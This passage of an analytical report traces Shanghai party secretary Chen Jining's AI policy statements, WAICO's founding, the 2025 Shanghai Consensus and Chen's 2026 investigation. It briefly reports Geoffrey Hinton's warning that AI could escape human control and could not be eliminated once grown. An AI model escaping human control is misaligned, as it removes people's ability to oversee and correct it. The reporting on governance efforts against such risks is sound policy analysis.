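On 24 July 2025, two days before the conference opened, Chen received Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists. Hinton's research on neural networks underlies today's language models and won him a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. He is also probably the best-known scientist to warn that AI could escape human control. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) summarises the meeting in a few sentences. Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and encouraged the visitors to pool their expertise through the conference. He said the goal was to develop a robust governance framework for AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction".

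The summary does not specify whether Chen meant a framework for Shanghai, for China or for the world, or what it would require of developers. It attributes a single reply to all the visitors, in which they praised the city's innovation, industry and governance and hoped for more exchange. Accounts of such meetings are nearly always this polite, so the summary cannot show whether Hinton raised his fears with Chen.

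He did raise them on stage two days later. Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, which makes a cute pet but is dangerous once grown, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). He said a tiger's owner can either train it not to attack or get rid of it, but Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* quotes him as adding, "For AI, we have no way to eliminate it."

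Part of his argument was that machines can learn from each other faster than people can. A sentence carries only about 100 bits of information, so people share knowledge slowly. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then average what they have learned, according to a translation of the speech by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

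Hinton thought countries would cooperate on keeping AI under human control, though he did not expect them to cooperate consistently against its dangerous uses. He said the techniques for making an AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If he is right, a government could share its safety methods without helping rivals build stronger models.

Hinton had come to Shanghai partly for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which two Shanghai research institutes helped host. The participants, including Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, agreed on a "Shanghai Consensus", which Yao and others released the evening before the opening. The consensus called on developers to test models thoroughly before deployment, with outside assessors, and to tell governments if a model could, for example, help non-experts make biochemical weapons. It also called for red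 lines that countries could verify, and for an international body in which national AI safety agencies would share information about risks and agree on tests.

Chen had a smaller role on 26 July than in any previous year. The official account, in Geopolitechs' translation, names him only in its last line, as one of two officials who "participated in the above activities", and does not identify who presided.

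### Li Qiang's proposal

Li mentioned machine hallucinations (facts that a model makes up), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI as risks that worried the public. He also thought that global governance was fragmented and that countries needed to agree on a framework and rules, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In response, he proposed WAICO, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai. As in 2024, he also offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

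The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its 13 points concern data centres, open-source software, better data, training for poorer countries and the spread of AI through industry. Geopolitechs contrasts the plan's support for the UN as the main channel for governance with the White House's AI plan, published days earlier, which emphasised American leadership in setting standards.

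The tenth point, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, "tiered and categorized management", systems for testing AI, shared information about threats, and research to make models easier to interpret. This is a little more specific than the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, especially on emergency response. But many of the verbs are "explore" and "promote", and the plan does not require developers to test a model before release or report a dangerous capability, both of which the scientists had asked for the previous evening.

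The other announcements included a new Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which was to help form a widely accepted framework and standards. In the exhibition halls, companies had shifted their focus from the size of their models to what customers could do with them. An executive at Midu, a Shanghai AI company, told local media that attention had turned to applications and how well they worked, Sixth Tone reported.

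### The signing in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Chen presided over the opening ceremony. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms this in its final sentence but reports none of Chen's words. Whoever presides at a Chinese official meeting normally opens it and introduces the speakers. This was a natural role for the host city's Party secretary, and a sign that Chen was still in good standing four months before the investigation.

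Xi told the guests that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai" and called it an answer to the Global South, meaning developing countries. He also promised 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years for people from those countries. He said China would set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and other groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI.

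The conference's closing document makes only limited claims about WAICO's progress. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) confirms that a signing ceremony for the founding agreement took place during the conference but does not list the signatories. It says WAICO "will be" the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. States often have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and an organisation needs staff and a budget before it can operate. On 25 August Chen was still telling city officials to help WAICO settle in Shanghai and start operating.

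WAICO's stated task is to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping developing countries build, use and govern AI. It is open to every country and will "maintain communication" with other international organisations. The statement does not give it power to inspect laboratories, set binding rules or settle disputes. The agreement itself may grant such powers, but WAICO is unlikely to send inspectors into a member's AI companies because respect for national sovereignty is one of its basic principles.

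A year earlier, the scientists had proposed a quite different body, which would have brought safety agencies together to share warnings and compare tests. That work matters most for the few countries whose companies build the strongest models, whereas WAICO is mainly for countries that do not build them. WAICO could still be useful for safety, since its tasks include help with governance, and a country without experts can hardly supervise the AI it imports.

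The four foreign speakers at the opening, including the UN secretary-general, congratulated China on the signing and hoped that WAICO would play an important role. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises their speeches in a single paragraph of praise, so it is impossible to tell how enthusiastic each speaker was.

Roberts's 2024 criticism that China mostly builds partnerships against Western dominance also applies to WAICO, an organisation for the Global South with its seat in China. Open membership partly answers this, but it will not mean much unless some of the rich countries with large AI companies join. Li argued in 2025 that governance was too fragmented, but a new organisation could fragment it further, especially as the UN now has both a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. China supports both, and the statement keeps the central role for the UN, so it is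 unclear what WAICO should do about common rules.

The Chair's Statement is stronger on safety than the 2024 declaration. Four of its 15 points deal mainly with safety. One repeats Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Another warns that the most advanced models could threaten power grids, banks, telecoms and transport, and asks leading companies to develop them "with prudence" and build in guardrails. A third requires clear limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may decide, and a way to trace what they have done. The fourth concerns terrorists and organised crime. But a chair's statement is not normally binding, and this one sets no deadlines.

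### What Chen said in 2026

The day after the opening, Chen met Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. TMTPost's *陈吉宁会见图灵奖得主、Openmind研究院首席科学家理查德·萨顿* (2026) carries a summary from a Shanghai news service. Chen first said that Xi's keynote had shown the way to healthier, safer and more orderly development. He said Shanghai would maintain "strategic agility" (战略敏捷), sustain its efforts over the long term (久久为功), strengthen basic research and improve conditions for innovation. He then invited Sutton to work more closely with the city's researchers. Sutton replied by talking about openness, sharing and education.

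Speed and patience had been the first of Chen's three pairs in 2023. He returned to the idea in different words on 11 September, when he visited the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a two-year-old school for AI researchers that the city runs jointly with a national ministry. He described AI as a long-term strategic task that needed "strategic resolve", and asked the institute for "agile action". Three years is a long time for an official to keep up a theme that does not come straight from a speech by Xi, and this theme is probably the closest Chen came to expressing a personal view of AI in public.

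According to Yicai's *加快向全球顶尖的人工智能学院进发* (2026), Chen wanted the institute's staff and students to study the nature of AI from first principles and look for new theories and new kinds of model. He was also briefed on the institute's efforts to encourage "non-consensus" innovation, meaning ideas that most experts do not yet accept. The report does not mention AI safety, and it uses the word "risk" only once, where Chen encourages researchers to take on "high-risk, high-value" basic research.

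His fullest statement on AI that year came between these two occasions, at a study session of the city's party leadership on 25 August. Zhou Bowen, the author of the 45-degree law, gave the lecture. The lecture's title referred to building a "highland of AI development and governance innovation", a phrase Chen had also used with Sutton, and the city's slogan now included governance. Chen then set out an agenda, which Yicai's *陈吉宁：强化基础研究和关键核心技术突破* (2026) reports from the city's official news account.

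On safety, he asked for more research on the key technologies of AI *anquan* (safety or security), a system for regulating AI by category and level of risk, and faster work on testing standards. The sentence ends with the usual call to coordinate development and *anquan*. "Safety" is the more natural translation here because the sentence concerns research and testing, though regulation by category could also cover political content.

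This clearly went further than Chen's 2023 remarks, which covered only standards, safety rules and ethical norms in general. All three requests had already appeared in the tenth point of the 2025 Action Plan, and the Chair's Statement had repeated the one on graded regulation a month before. Chen was somewhat firmer than either international document. Both call for countries to "explore" graded management, while he told officials to establish it and make it complete (建立健全).

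The industrial part of the agenda is much longer and more detailed. The safety sentence takes up 59 of about 570 Chinese characters, a tenth of the total, compared with a fifth for governance and *anquan* in the summary of the 2023 speech. An editor may have shortened either text, so the fall from a fifth to a tenth is weak evidence. The difference in detail is harder to explain away:

| Subject | What Chen asked for on 25 August 2026 |
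|---|---|
| Industry | AI in manufacturing and services, large-scale uses that others can follow, model companies |
| Products | New consumer devices, mass production of robots |
| Government | AI agents for official work |
| Computing and data | Clusters of powerful computers, computing platforms that become cloud providers, a market in specialised training text |
| Companies and finance | Suitable financial products, support for Mosu Space and for "one-person companies" |
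| People | Training for engineers who install AI at customers' sites, recruitment of leading scientists |
| Safety | Research on key technologies, graded regulation, testing standards |
| International | The yearly conference, practical support for WAICO |

On industry, Chen named the sectors, the kind of engineer and the size of company he had in mind, but he did not specify which dangers safety research should address, which systems would fall into the strictest category, or who would run the tests. His agenda includes no budget or date for either industry or safety.

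### What the city had already done

Shanghai had begun work on each of the safety items before August. Graded regulation had been part of city law since 2022, at least in outline. The testing centre from the 2023 conference and the evaluation service at Mosu Space were in place. Research was probably furthest ahead because of the safety work at Zhou's laboratory. The report of the August session announces no new law, institution or fund for any of the three.

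The city was spending heavily on the industry. China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026) describes an AI sector backed by a fund of 100 billion yuan, about two and a half times the value of the projects that companies signed at the 2024 conference. Xuhui, the district where Mosu Space is located, had a quarter of the city's key AI companies, a quarter of its chip designers and more than a quarter of its registered developers of large models. At the 2026 conference, Dongfang Suanxin, a local start-up, displayed an array of 512 of its own AI chips. In 2023, Chen had promised support for chip development.

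Shanghai also continued to treat AI as a way to make the city safer. A week before the study session, it published a five-year plan for a "resilient and safe city" with an "AI+" programme, according to a headline in Yicai. Here *anquan* means protection from urban hazards rather than from AI.

### The investigation

The party's discipline commission and the National Commission of Supervision announced on 24 November 2026 that they were investigating Chen for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". Xinhua's two-sentence report contains no further detail. Caixin's *陈吉宁被查* (2026) notes that five days earlier he was still carrying out ordinary duties, including a visit to the state shipping company COSCO.

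The authorities have not published any evidence for the allegation against Chen. Reuters describes the official phrase as a common euphemism for corruption, but it can cover other things. Reporters could not reach Chen for comment, and it was unclear whether he had a lawyer. If the case comes to trial, a conviction is almost certain because the party controls the courts, so even a verdict would be weak evidence of what he did.

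None of the published reasons concerns AI. Bishop, who follows Chinese elite politics, wrote on the day of the announcement, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." Chen Jining is the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall, after two generals and a former party secretary of Xinjiang. None of the four cases has a known connection with AI policy, so there is no basis for reading the investigation as a judgement on Chen's views about AI development or safety. The last Shanghai secretary to come under investigation in office was Chen Liangyu in 2006, who received 18 years in prison for corruption.

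The city's party leadership met on the evening of the announcement and declared its support. Its statement, in Phoenix's *陈吉宁被查，上海市委表态* (2026), does not mention AI but calls on officials to "better coordinate development and *anquan*". Chen had ended his sentence on AI safety with the same words (更好统筹发展和安全) three months before, but here they introduce a passage about urban hazards and social stability. The phrase is a party formula that fits almost any subject, which is a good reason to give more weight to the three specific requests in August than to the formula that followed them.

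Institutions began removing Chen from their public history within a day or so. Tsinghua University deleted him from the list of past presidents on its website, and its environment school took down photographs from his time as head of department, according to Sing Tao Daily's *陳吉寧接受調查 上海市委書記職務受關注* (2026). That report covers only the university. Removals from Shanghai's government websites are less well documented and best treated as unconfirmed.

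Deletions on the city's sites would matter more for his record on AI, because the city's press office and party newspapers wrote most of the summaries. Commercial outlets such as Yicai and TMTPost republished several of them, including the ones on the August agenda and the meeting with Sutton, so his main points should survive. But some of these copies are shorter than the originals.

Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing* (2026) reports that Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, became Shanghai's party secretary on 7 December 2026 and will hold both posts. Zhang and Chen are both 62 and joined the Politburo at the same time. Zhang spent much of his career at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, and has overseen industry, state-owned companies and disaster relief as vice-premier. He also attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. AsiaOne's *China taps vice premier to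 lead Shanghai after shock purge* (2026) reports that on his first day he told Shanghai's officials to take Chen's case as a lesson and remain "loyal, clean and responsible". Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the appointment showed that Xi's priorities for his next term were "tech security and industrial policy".
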